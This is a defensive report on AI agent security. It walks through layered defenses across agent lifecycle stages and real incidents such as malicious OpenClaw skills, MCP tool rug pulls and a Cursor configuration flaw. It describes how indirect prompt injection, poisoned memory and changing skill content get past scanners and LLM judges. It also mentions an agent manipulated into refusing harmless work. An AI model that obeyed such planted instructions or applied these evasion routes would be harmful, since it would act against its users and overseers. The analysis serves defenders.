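# AI agent failures that pass between the security defenses at each stage of operation

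## How an agent runs and where its defenses are placed

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to take actions as well as write text. A user gives it a goal, and the agent reads files or web pages, plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software, for instance by sending an email or running a command. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts: the model, a memory, a set of tools, and the outside environment that the tools reach. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a mailbox search or a command that deletes a file.

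Attacks and mistakes can enter through any part of an agent, so designers put defenses at each one. Computer security has long called this defense in depth. It has a weakness in agents because each part's output becomes the next part's input. Bad input can pass both an early check and a later one, and still cause harm that neither check covers.

*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a layered security design, divides an agent's operation into five stages: initialization (loading), input, memory, decision and execution. A layer is the defense attached to one stage. This division is a convention, and others draw it slightly differently. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis from an overlapping team, calls the third stage "inference" and includes the model's reasoning in it along with its memory. The stages also overlap in running software. Saving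 a note to memory is usually a tool call, so AgentWard's prototype runs its memory check and its execution check at the same moment, just before the call.

### One request, from loading to reply

Suppose an office uses an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, attributes OpenClaw's popularity to its ease of use, especially its access to local files, links to messaging apps, long-term memory and add-ons, but cautions that its built-in security controls are limited. The user has connected a mailbox and installed an add-on for writing to visitors, and now asks the assistant to tell Friday's visitor how to get into the building.

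The add-on is a skill, a package of written instructions, and often code, that gives an agent a new ability. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains how a skill loads. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. It loads the full instructions when the model judges the skill relevant, and any further files after that. All of this text goes into the context window, the text the model uses to work out its next step. However, the agent can run a script inside the skill without loading the script's text into the context window. A filter that checks only the context window therefore misses the script's code, so only the scan at loading and the controls at execution remain to catch a harmful script. Anthropic advises users to audit skills from less trusted sources, especially their code dependencies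 and anything that connects to an outside network.

Next the assistant searches the mailbox and finds a message from the building manager saying that the front entrance is closed for repairs this week and visitors should use the side door. The message is now in the context window with the user's request and the skill's instructions, and the model has no built-in way to keep them separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database can hold commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. A sentence in an email can therefore affect the model much as an order from the user would.

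In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in their CV for the screening system to approve it. The attacker needs no access to the agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, emails, web pages and attachments can carry such instructions even when only the owner can message the assistant. The usual defense is a filter on incoming text, which either matches fixed patterns or uses a trained model. Kim and colleagues find that attackers who adapt to the model-based filters often get past them, while the pattern-based ones take a lot of human work and generalize poorly. A filter would be useless if it blocked messages like the building manager's email, which contains no attack.

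The assistant then saves a note that visitors use the side door. Persistent memory consists of notes, files or records that an agent keeps and reads again in later sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent's memory is a set of plain text files. A long-term file and a file of user preferences load at the start of a session, notes from the last two days load with a fresh session, and a background process promotes selected notes into the long-term file. OpenClaw records where the text came from, keeps files marked untrusted out of the automatic context, and bars untrusted material from promotion. It also warns users that memory "does not enforce policy", so a note reading "ask before paying anyone" is only text for the model to consider. Anthropic likewise tells users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that the model treats memory as context. To guarantee that an action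 is blocked, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a routine that runs before the tool call. A hook can serve as a deterministic check, a fixed rule or permission that gives the same verdict on the same input without relying on a model's judgment.

The model now plans to fill in the skill's template, mention the side door and send the reply. Fixed rules are bad at judging whether that plan fits the user's request, because the answer depends on meaning. Designers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an input, plan or action is safe. They must also choose what information to give the judge, which involves a tradeoff. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and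 removed tool results because they can contain hostile text. Without this information, however, the judge cannot trace where details come from. When reviewing the letter to the visitor, it would have the request and the outgoing email but not the building manager's message, so it could not tell whether the detail about the side door came from the mailbox or the model had invented it.

At the execution stage, the assistant calls the email tool. Permissions determine which tools, files and accounts it may use, and a sandbox, a closed-off environment, limits what a program can access on the machine or the network. David C would put most of the effort here, into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do, and cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that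 party's level, so an assistant that reads mail from strangers would have no access to privileged tools. The rule is attractive, but an email assistant that followed it strictly might not be able to do much. Actual settings can be far looser. According to ClawDocs, an apparently unofficial guide, OpenClaw has no sandbox and no approval prompts by default.

An approval prompt stops the agent and asks a person to allow the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of these prompts. It also describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also working on someone else's toy project and had little to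 lose, so careful engineers working on their own systems may well do better. But the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and that decline is harder to attribute to these limitations.

The last step is output, when the assistant tells the user that the letter has gone and shows a small map. AgentWard has no separate stage for output, but it should have one, because displaying a reply can send data. A browser fetches an image as soon as the page includes its address, and the request carries whatever text the address contains. Kim and colleagues describe leaks in which private data leaves inside a web address that software fetches automatically. The agent makes no tool call to send the data, so a check on tool calls can't stop the leak.

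### What each layer inspects and what it takes on trust

Zhang and colleagues give each stage a trust boundary, a point where material passes between parties or components that deserve different levels of trust. The table uses their five stages and adds a sixth, output.

| Stage and boundary | Usual defense | What it inspects | What it takes on trust | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading: runtime and supply chain | Scan of skills, plugins and settings; signatures | Files, dependencies and declared permissions at the time of the scan | The publisher, and any outside service the skill relies on | Later changes to the skill; how the model will apply its instructions to a particular task |
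| Input: instruction and data | Filter on emails, web pages and tool results | Arriving text, often one item at a time | Skills and settings that passed at loading | What the agent will do with the text; harmless pieces that add up over several turns |
| Memory: transient and persistent state | Check on writes; record of sources; rules on what loads | The proposed note and, in some systems, its origin | Text already in the context window | The future task in which the note will matter; conditions that the note left out |
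| Decision: intent and plan | LLM judge | The request, the proposed action, sometimes more of the context | Remembered facts, and the authority behind the request | Anything the designers withheld from it; whether a fact behind the plan still holds |
| Execution: agent and environment | Permissions, sandbox, command rules, approval prompts | The concrete call: command, file, recipient | That a permitted action serves the user's purpose | The reason for the call; errors inside a permitted message |
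| Output: agent and reader, or rendered page | Filter on replies; limits on links and automatic fetches | The finished text and its addresses | The facts in the reply, and the software that displays it | What the page or the reader does afterwards |

Existing defenses look weakest in the column on trust. Deng and colleagues argue that vetting at loading relies on a skill not changing after the scan, although an update can turn a harmless skill into a harmful one. They say most input filters are based on the assumption of a single exchange with no history. They also point out that good input filtering achieves little once the loading stage is compromised, and that a sandbox cannot repair a poisoned memory.

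Zhang and colleagues want deterministic enforcement at loading and execution, and see a use for checks on meaning in the three stages between. This division seems reasonable, because fixed rules suit file signatures and network addresses but not a user's intentions. But it relies on language models for the middle stages, and a model that judges hostile text has the same trouble separating instructions from data as the agent it supervises. One way to address this is to withhold tool results from the judge, as Anthropic does.

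### The loop, and what gets lost at a handoff

In practice, the stages form a loop. The mailbox search was an action, and its result came back as new input. The note about the side door was an output of one session and will be context in another. An agent on a long task repeats the loop many times, each time working from text it produced or fetched earlier.

A month later, long after the repairs are finished, the user asks the assistant to write to another visitor. The assistant loads the note with the rest of its memory and recommends the side door in the letter, but the visitor finds the door locked. The assistant had left out "this week" when it wrote the note. Yet the input filter had correctly found no hidden instruction in the manager's email. A check on the memory write would have found a true statement from a trusted colleague. The judge would have found a letter that the user had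 asked for, and the permission rules allow the assistant to send mail.

This is a cross-stage failure, which enters at one stage and does harm at a later one after passing the checks at both. It slipped through at a handoff, where one stage starts from what another produced or approved. Here the handoff lost a condition. A handoff can also lose the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent chose. Anthropic describes this in Claude Code, where a main agent can pass part of a job to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs its judge when the main agent delegates a task, while the task is still recognizable as the agent's own choice, and again when the results come back.

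Deliberate attacks use the same gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, separates the point where an attacker inserts something from the condition that activates it. Among attacks inserted through a skill's files, it counts 22 that activate when code runs or builds and 11 that activate on installation, loading or update. Another ten enter when the agent writes a note to memory and take effect when it recalls that note. These counts cover attacks in the literature and don't measure how often each happens, but they show that many known attacks are out of reach of a check that runs only once, on entry.

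### Coverage and redundancy

A set of layers can be complete in two senses. It has coverage if every stage has a defense, and redundancy if every threat meets more than one. Writers on agent security use "defense in depth" for both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats the defenses at different stages as complements, each aimed mainly at a different failure, which is chiefly an argument for coverage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues for redundancy by calling for independent controls that each compensate for the others' failures.

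A design can cover every threat while assigning few of them to more than one layer. Deng and colleagues list fifteen threats and mark which of five layers is meant to mitigate each one. Ten threats, including malicious plugins, prompt injection and memory poisoning, are assigned to a single layer, and the other five are assigned to two. The matrix records design goals, not test results, and it somewhat understates the overlap because it lists causes and effects as separate threats. For example, if a malicious plugin steals files, the loading layer could catch the plugin and the execution layer could catch the theft. The execution layer provides this second check only for harm it can recognize, which would not include a letter that names the wrong door.

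Products show the same pattern. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's system for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts file access and network traffic. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* lists prompt injection detection among the areas where NemoClaw adds no independent protection. Someone who runs both therefore relies on OpenClaw alone to filter hostile text as it comes in.

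Many agents have defenses at some stages but not others. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found input filters in only two, both of them web-browsing agents. All three coding agents asked for human approval, but none of the web agents did. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of open agent systems, found no protection of memory integrity in its matrix of defenses, though OpenClaw's source records now partly fill that gap. Proposed safeguards also focus on the point where bad material enters. Of the 452 that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 247 try to keep bad material out, 141 try to detect it, 48 contain the damage, and 16 repair or recover from it. Sandboxes and approval prompts belong to the containment group, and *Clawed and Dangerous* notes that they do not keep malicious content out of the agent's context.

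Adding a second check for the same threat helps to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the combined rate only if the misses are statistically independent. A second input filter would have passed the building manager's email for the same reason the first one did.

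## What published lifecycle designs cover on paper

Designers who put a defense at every stage of an agent usually claim redundancy as well as coverage. Their papers document the intended coverage well but give only weak evidence of what the defenses would catch. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one full-lifecycle design as "mainly a defense blueprint" whose effectiveness needs broader validation. That description also fits the two designs this section examines most closely, *Taming OpenClaw* and AgentWard.

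### How many layers each threat meets

In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng and colleagues conclude that their five layers are redundant, so an attacker cannot compromise the system through a single point of failure. Their matrix only partly supports this, because it assigns most threats to one layer and none to more than two. The table below regroups the matrix by layer. Context drift means an agent gradually loses track of its original task over a long run, and lateral movement means an attack spreads to other machines.

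| Layer | Threats that only this layer covers | Threats it shares with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Malicious plugins | Leaked credentials and insecure configuration (both with execution) |
| Input | Prompt injection; extraction of the developer's hidden instructions | Malicious files (with execution) |
| Memory | Memory poisoning | Context drift (with decision) |
| Decision | Goal hijacking; bypass of the model's safety policies | Context drift (with memory); manipulated choice of tools (with execution) |
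| Execution | Arbitrary code execution; privilege escalation; data theft; lateral movement | Leaked credentials and insecure configuration (with loading); malicious files (with input); manipulated choice of tools (with decision) |

Each layer is the only defense against at least one threat. If the memory layer fails, the matrix lists no other defense against memory poisoning, and if the execution layer fails, it lists none against four threats. Five threats are covered by more than one layer, and the execution layer helps cover four of them. Without it, context drift would be the only threat still covered by two layers.

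The overlap is somewhat larger in practice, because one attack can pass through several rows of the matrix. Deng and colleagues therefore describe the execution layer as a boundary designed on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed. But that layer would not have helped in two of the paper's demonstrations. In one, a web page causes the agent to print a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. In the other, a false rule in memory causes it to refuse a harmless programming request. Neither involves a dangerous command or an outgoing file, so a sandbox has nothing to contain. The decision layer might well detect that the agent has abandoned the task, but the matrix does not list it as a defense against prompt injection or memory poisoning.

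Deng and colleagues also state a general guarantee that no untrusted input, change of state or plan should affect the outside world without meeting the security conditions of its own stage. The rule is sensible, but a failure can still meet the conditions at every stage, as the office assistant's letter about the side door did.

The loading layer raises a more serious problem because, according to Deng and colleagues, a compromised startup environment invalidates every later security assumption. In their design, a successful check at loading produces a manifest, a fixed record of what the system has approved, and the later layers audit the agent's behavior against it. They suggest anchoring the manifest in secure hardware, which would stop an attacker from altering it but would not correct a mistaken approval. A malicious plugin approved by mistake could therefore undermine all the other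 layers, yet the matrix assigns only one layer to malicious plugins. The design also treats some components as trusted at every layer, including the agent's core software, the host operating system and the model's weights, so attacks on them are outside its scope.

The paper is more persuasive in its criticism of existing defenses. Apart from the weaknesses at loading and input, Deng and colleagues find that memory protections mostly react to drift after it has begun. When they wrote in March 2026, OpenClaw had no continuous monitor that could detect hostile changes building up among ordinary ones. At the decision stage, they say the test suites AgentDojo and ASB mainly describe attacks rather than stop them, and that OpenClaw had no mechanism for checking planned actions against the user's goals. At execution, they cite research in which attackers escaped from sandboxes, and they note the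 lack of secure rollback, which would return a system to an earlier state after damage. Their broadest complaint is that designers build these defenses as isolated fixes. In one of their own cases, a series of reasonable-looking steps ended in an outage, which illustrates the danger of judging each step alone.

Tests of running systems suggest that removing a risky feature can do more than adding a check. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compared OpenClaw with two hardened relatives, NemoClaw and SeClaw, using five language models. On average, 53.5% of attempted attacks succeeded on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. Much of SeClaw's advantage came from its inability to load plugins bundled with skills and from its narrower configuration format, which rules out six of the ten attacks in one category. Its audit and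 validation modules produced smaller gains. These restrictions also mean that SeClaw's users lose some functions that OpenClaw and NemoClaw offer.

### AgentWard's principles and prototype

AgentWard, which appeared a month after *Taming OpenClaw*, addresses the complaint about isolated fixes. Zhang and colleagues base it on four principles. The first, full-lifecycle coverage, puts a layer at every stage so that an attack can meet several. Another, zero-trust enforcement, means that each layer must treat everything before it as possibly compromised, including the agent's memory and the verdicts of earlier layers, so approval at one stage is never enough to pass the next.

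The third principle, heterogeneous defense, means that the layers should rely on different kinds of evidence, protect different things and intervene in different ways. If they all use similar detection logic, an attacker who finds a way around it can bypass every layer, causing "correlated failures across the framework". The last principle, cross-layer coordination, means that the layers share what they find.

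AgentWard's layers share a security state, a running record of warnings, trust labels and each layer's judgments. If the input layer flags a document as suspicious but can't confirm an attack, it can let the document through with a marker. Without the shared state, it would have to either block a document that may be harmless or let it through with no warning to later layers. The memory layer can take the marker into account when the agent tries to save something from the document, and the decision layer can do the same when the agent cites the document to justify a risky action. The execution layer can respond by cutting permissions or asking for approval. Zhang and colleagues also want the system to learn from past attacks, so that an attack caught only at execution would help the earlier layers recognize similar ones.

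The prototype is an OpenClaw plugin in which a single adapter collects events from three hooks and passes them to the five layers. The first hook runs before OpenClaw assembles the model's prompt, and the loading layer uses it to look for malicious skills and unsafe settings. The second runs before OpenClaw stores a message, so that the input layer can inspect messages from tools and an LLM judge in the decision layer can review the agent's own messages. The third runs before a tool call. The execution layer compares every call with patterns of dangerous commands, and the memory layer runs only if the call would change a memory file.

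The prototype therefore checks a memory when the agent writes it but not when the agent reads it, although the design gives the memory layer control over both. A check at reading could have helped with the note about the side door, for instance by comparing the note's age with the new request.

The prototype is narrower than the design in other ways. The design keeps knowledge of attacks from one session to the next, but Zhang and colleagues describe the prototype's security state as per-session. Their undated project page lists several functions as still in progress, including detecting context drift, recovering memory from saved checkpoints, automatic rollback, and tracing suspect material across layers.

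Two case studies show how the layers should work together. In the first, a user installs a skill with an innocent description and hidden instructions in its files. The loading layer detects the mismatch, but the evidence may be too weak to justify blocking the skill, so the layer records a warning. Later, during an ordinary programming task, the agent begins working toward reading a sensitive file and sending it out. The decision layer compares the plan with the user's request and the earlier warning, and finds that the plan goes beyond the task. The execution layer, which has tightened the session's permissions in response to the accumulated risk, blocks the attempt.

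The second case starts with a hidden instruction in a web page or tool result. The input layer can warn the agent, restrict its tools for a time, or keep the contaminated result out of storage. If the instruction still influences the agent, the agent typically tries next to write it into a memory file, and the memory layer blocks the write. Zhang and colleagues also consider what would happen if that write succeeded. In a later conversation, the poisoned memory could lead the agent to issue commands that overload the machine, and the execution layer would recognize the pattern of those commands and block them.

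Zhang and colleagues say that they wanted to show where the controls go and how they coordinate, and that they report no benchmark totals. The paper doesn't give the share of attacks that AgentWard stops or the share of harmless actions it blocks. Users can switch off each layer separately, which would make it fairly easy to measure what each one adds, but the case studies don't include that comparison.

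The cases also differ in how much redundancy they show. In the first, the later layers act partly on the loading layer's warning, so a single suspicion partly explains the response at all three stages. We don't know whether the judge would have questioned the plan without that warning. The second case comes closer to a separate second check, because a fixed pattern for dangerous commands works without an earlier warning. An earlier warning probably wouldn't have been available anyway, since the attack resumes in a new session and the prototype's warnings belong to the old one.

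### Coordination and independence

Shared warnings make layers more useful to each other, but also more dependent on each other. For example, suppose that 100 attacks reach an agent and a judge catches 60 of them on its own. Now add a scan at loading that can't block attacks but warns the judge about 60 of the 100. With these warnings, the judge catches 90% of the flagged attacks and still catches 60% of the others. It misses 6 flagged attacks and 16 unflagged ones, for a total of 22 instead of 40.

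But the judge may also come to treat the absence of a warning as a good sign. If the judge then catches only 40% of the unflagged attacks, it misses 30 attacks in total, which is still fewer than it would miss working alone. However, an adaptive attacker, who knows the defenses and adjusts the attack to them, might learn to avoid the scan's warnings. All 100 attacks would then arrive unflagged, and the judge would miss 60 of them, more than if it had never seen the scan's results.

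Zero trust is meant to prevent this. If the judge examines unflagged material as strictly as it would have without the scan, an attacker who avoids every warning only brings the misses back up to 40. A fixed rule can easily meet this condition, because its author can write it so that a warning adds restrictions and the absence of one never removes any. It is harder to be sure that a language model meets it, because the model could treat an empty list of warnings as a sign of safety even if its instructions tell it not to. Zhang and colleagues require the judge to be equally strict but don't test whether it is. A test would compare the judge's miss rate on the same unflagged attacks with and without access to the shared record.

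False warnings also spread between layers. If the input layer flags a harmless document, every later layer may become stricter about work that uses it, and the agent could end up asking for approval repeatedly. The layers also share the record and the adapter. If the adapter fails to pass on an event, none of the layers can act on it, however different their methods are.

AgentWard also proposes using varied mechanisms, and its prototype does so to a degree, matching fixed patterns at execution and using an LLM judge for decisions. However, the design also calls for reusable analysis tools that several layers apply to skills, inputs, memories, plans and actions. Reuse saves work and keeps verdicts consistent, but a blind spot in one tool would appear in every layer that uses it. This is in tension with the warning about similar detection logic, and the paper doesn't specify how much sharing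 is too much.

Deng and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They call for a mixture of checks on wording, meaning and system behavior, but all three middle layers of their design rely on models to judge meaning. A small trained model classifies incoming text, a filter looks for contradictions and hidden instructions in proposed memories, and a separate verifier model compares the plan with the user's intent. These models receive different inputs, which should help, but they may still miss the same attacks, particularly if they come from the same model family or were trained on similar examples. Deng and colleagues would add formal verification at the decision stage, which can prove that a plan breaks no fixed rule, but they accept that fixed rules can't capture every way of hijacking an agent's purpose.

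Other designs also share information. *SafeHarness* (2026), a four-layer design, labels incoming content with its origin so that later layers can decide how far to trust it. Sharing a document's origin seems safer than sharing a verdict on it, because a later layer can use the origin without relying on the first layer's judgment. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) later set out to measure whether fixed rules and LLM judges actually miss different cases.

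### Gaps on the map of defenses

Both lifecycle designs list their own layers, while *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* maps published defenses onto a grid. The rows are seven parts of an agent system, which the survey calls layers although they are places to defend, not defenses. The columns are the time between planting an attack and its harm. The first three cover harm within the same model call, later in the same session, and in a later session by way of memory. The last has no such limit and covers slow drift and dormant attacks that wait for a trigger. Each number below counts the defense types claimed to cover that row and column.

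| Part of the system | Same model call | Later in the session | A later session | Drift or dormant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tools | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination between agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ecosystem of installed components | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and logging | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

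Seven of the 28 cells are empty, and six more depend on a single type of defense. One of those six is important for cross-stage failures because it covers attacks planted in one session that act through tools in a later one. Its only defense is human review, which gets less reliable as the volume rises, according to the survey. Two others of the six rely on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings and, according to the survey, can't yet explain an agent's behavior over many steps.

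The survey calls the map an "upper bound" on coverage because it counts what defenses claim to do. The claims in the two right-hand columns are also hard to check, since all ten security benchmarks in the survey cover only attacks that finish within one session. None of them would show whether a defense against poisoned memory works across sessions.

The zeros are less certain than they look. One person assigned all the papers to cells, with no second coder to compare against, and the survey claims no precision finer than plus or minus one for any cell. Its robustness tests cover a companion grid that counts research papers, not the grid of defenses. The survey also recommends controls against backdoored models, such as verifying where model files came from, even though the matching cell for the trained model shows zero. A zero therefore means only that the author assigned no type of defense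 to the cell, not that no defense exists. The sample consists of 15 defense papers by one count in the survey and 18 by another, and it leaves out most defenses that companies have deployed without publishing a paper.

In another respect, the survey understates the problem. At least four of the seven empty cells contain documented attacks, rather than the three it reports. Its companion grid has papers in six of the seven, and those on dormant attacks in trained models include demonstrations of backdoors that survive safety training.

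The survey supports its case for defending every part of the system with a theorem. Take a defense that reads only one kind of data, such as the text that tools return, and an attack that changes only some other kind, such as a model's weights. By assumption, the data that the defense reads looks statistically the same with or without the attack. In symbols, if *X* is that data, the theorem says

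P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack), whenever *X* has the same distribution in both cases.

If an attack leaves no trace in the part of the system that a defense watches, the defense raises alerts as often as it would without the attack, so it cannot detect it. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. It is a good argument for coverage, because an attacker can always target a part that nobody watches. It is of little use for assessing redundancy, because it excludes attacks that leave traces in several parts, as most cross-stage failures do. For example, a poisoned email that leads to a bad note and then to a wrong payment leaves evidence at three layers, but whether any of them would detect it is an empirical question.

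One cell is empty in both of the survey's grids, which list no defenses and no papers for dormant attacks in the ecosystem of installed components. In these attacks, a component passes inspection and behaves well until a trigger makes it harmful. The gap may reflect the survey's choice of sources more than a real absence, because its search covered academic databases and mostly excluded vendor advisories and red-team reports, where evidence of such attacks would probably appear first.

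## Incidents in which a component approved at loading did harm later

Vendor advisories and security firms' reports describe components that became harmful after passing inspection. The cases below differ mainly in what changed after approval, which largely determines whether the vendor's fix would stop a similar attack.

### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer outside tools. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model uses to determine when and how to call the tool. Anyone who controls the description can therefore put instructions for the model in it.

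In April 2025 Invariant Labs, an AI security company, demonstrated a "rug pull", in which a server offers a harmless tool, the user approves it, and the server then replaces the tool's description with one that contains malicious instructions. The user approves the tool at loading, but the harm comes later, when the model plans and acts on the new description. Asking the user to confirm each tool call might catch the attack. But in a related attack, Invariant Labs found that the confirmation prompt in Cursor, an AI code editor, didn't show the tool's full input, so the user couldn't see that it included a secret key.

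The security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, quoted by the technology writer Mello, says the MCP specification deliberately allows tools to change after approval without new consent. If so, fixing one product leaves the problem in all the others. But PolicyLayer, a security vendor, knew of no publicly named victim of this attack as of April 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from a demonstration.

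Cursor had a similar flaw in how it handled configuration files. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that a project could include a file listing MCP servers, each with a name and a command to start it. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and tied that approval to the name. An attacker could get a harmless command approved, then replace it under the same name. Cursor would run the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again.

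CERT.hr's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-54136*, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. It also shows that the attacker needed permission to edit the shared project or a way to change files on the victim's machine. The danger therefore came mostly from malicious colleagues or compromised accounts.

Check Point, the security company where Charikov and colleagues work, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new prompt. This fixes the handoff for the text of the configuration if the user reads the prompt, but it doesn't cover things that the text only points to. If someone replaces the program that a command starts, the command stays the same. The configuration also stays the same when a server rewrites its tool descriptions, so comparing configurations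 would not stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026 the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and by February 16 it had found 824 among more than 10,700. In most known attacks on ClawHub, a skill offers a harmless-looking task but requires the user or agent to install a fake dependency first. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this pattern in 607 of the 703 malicious skills it examined from the marketplace. These skills came from a few large campaigns, so the share reflects those attackers' habits more than the range of possible attacks.

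OpenClaw responded in February by adding scans from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. ClawHub computes a hash of each skill, a short fingerprint of the package's exact contents. VirusTotal then looks up the hash or scans the package, and a language model summarizes what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approves skills that this model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, and that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature.

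Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. Three were simply missed at loading. Two of these used the familiar fake prerequisite, and the third included a file with 22 MB of padding, which takes advantage of the fact that scanners tend to skip very large files.

A fourth skill, which gave advice on financial products, was closer to a cross-stage failure. Each time it ran, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with referral links that earned the publisher money and that the skill required the agent to use. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill. The harm occurred at the output stage, when the agent gave the user biased advice. A sandbox that allowed the fetch would have had little else to block,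 and a filter on replies would probably have treated the links as ordinary. The loading scan had the best chance of catching the problem, because the instruction to use referral links was in the skill's own text.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and ClawHub began working with NVIDIA on further screening. These measures improve the check at loading, but an approved skill can still fetch new content from its publisher.

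### Changes outside the package, and changes in later versions

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested this gap. It published a web-design skill that required a Google design tool. The skill's instructions had the agent install the tool by following a link to documentation on a domain that AIR controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link at first led to the genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skills.sh marketplace, cleared the package. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. In the demonstration, the script only sent the user's address to AIR.

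Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill reached 26,000 agents, a figure from AIR, which sells security products. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's history on the code-hosting site GitHub and found the file still online in September. The only sign of trouble was the wrong web address. Hoppe points out that the instructions were good practice for a new software library: follow the current documentation, install what is missing and don't bother the user with the details.

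The later stages had little basis for blocking the installation. A judge at the decision stage would have been evaluating a step that an approved skill called for, for a task the user had requested. Daily re-scans of the package would probably not have helped either, because the package never changed. They could have caught the attack only if the linked domain had gained a bad reputation.

Criminals used a simpler version of the same tactic that summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills on skills.sh that targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The skills gathered installs while clean, and the attackers added malware on July 11. By August 2 the family had more than 1.7 million installs. That total includes repeat installs, and apparently installs from before July 11, so it doesn't measure how many people received the malware.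 One component fetched a second program that collected passwords and access keys.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Removal therefore leaves the earlier approval in force on machines that already have the skill.

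An attacker may also be able to take over a listing that someone else created. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that the marketplaces skills.sh and SkillsDirectory could deliver skills straight from GitHub rather than from their own copies. If the owner of a repository (a project's folder on GitHub) changes their account name, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and control what the listing delivers. The study found 121 listed skills that depended on seven repositories that could be taken over this way. Exposure was modest, with a median of 25 downloads among the skills for which skills.sh had figures. Holzbauer and colleagues reserved the account names to keep attackers out and advised the marketplaces to host skills themselves, as ClawHub does.

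### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-documented audit of community skills. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analyzed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short or non-English skills, and those whose repositories had disappeared. A rule-based scanner and a set of text classifiers selected candidates, and a language model then checked each one. This process found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, and Liu and colleagues estimate the true share at 23–30%. Two security researchers also labeled 200 skills by hand. In that sample, 86.7% of the skills flagged by the process were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones.

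"Vulnerable" here covers deliberate malware, careless code, and risky practices such as requesting more file access than the task needs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish between these. They classify 5.2% of skills as high-severity and say that the patterns in these skills strongly suggest malicious intent. But severity depends only on the pattern, so a legitimate tool that handles passwords could be classified as high-severity too.

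Studies that confirm whether skills are malicious find far fewer cases. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspicious ones and, by observing their behavior, confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the total. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned roughly 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 that its tool flagged. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three marketplaces that already claimed to run security checks. Both studies could confirm only skills that their own tools had flagged, so the real numbers are probably higher. Koi's figures for ClawHub, 12% at first and about 8% later, show how much the rate can vary between marketplaces and over time.

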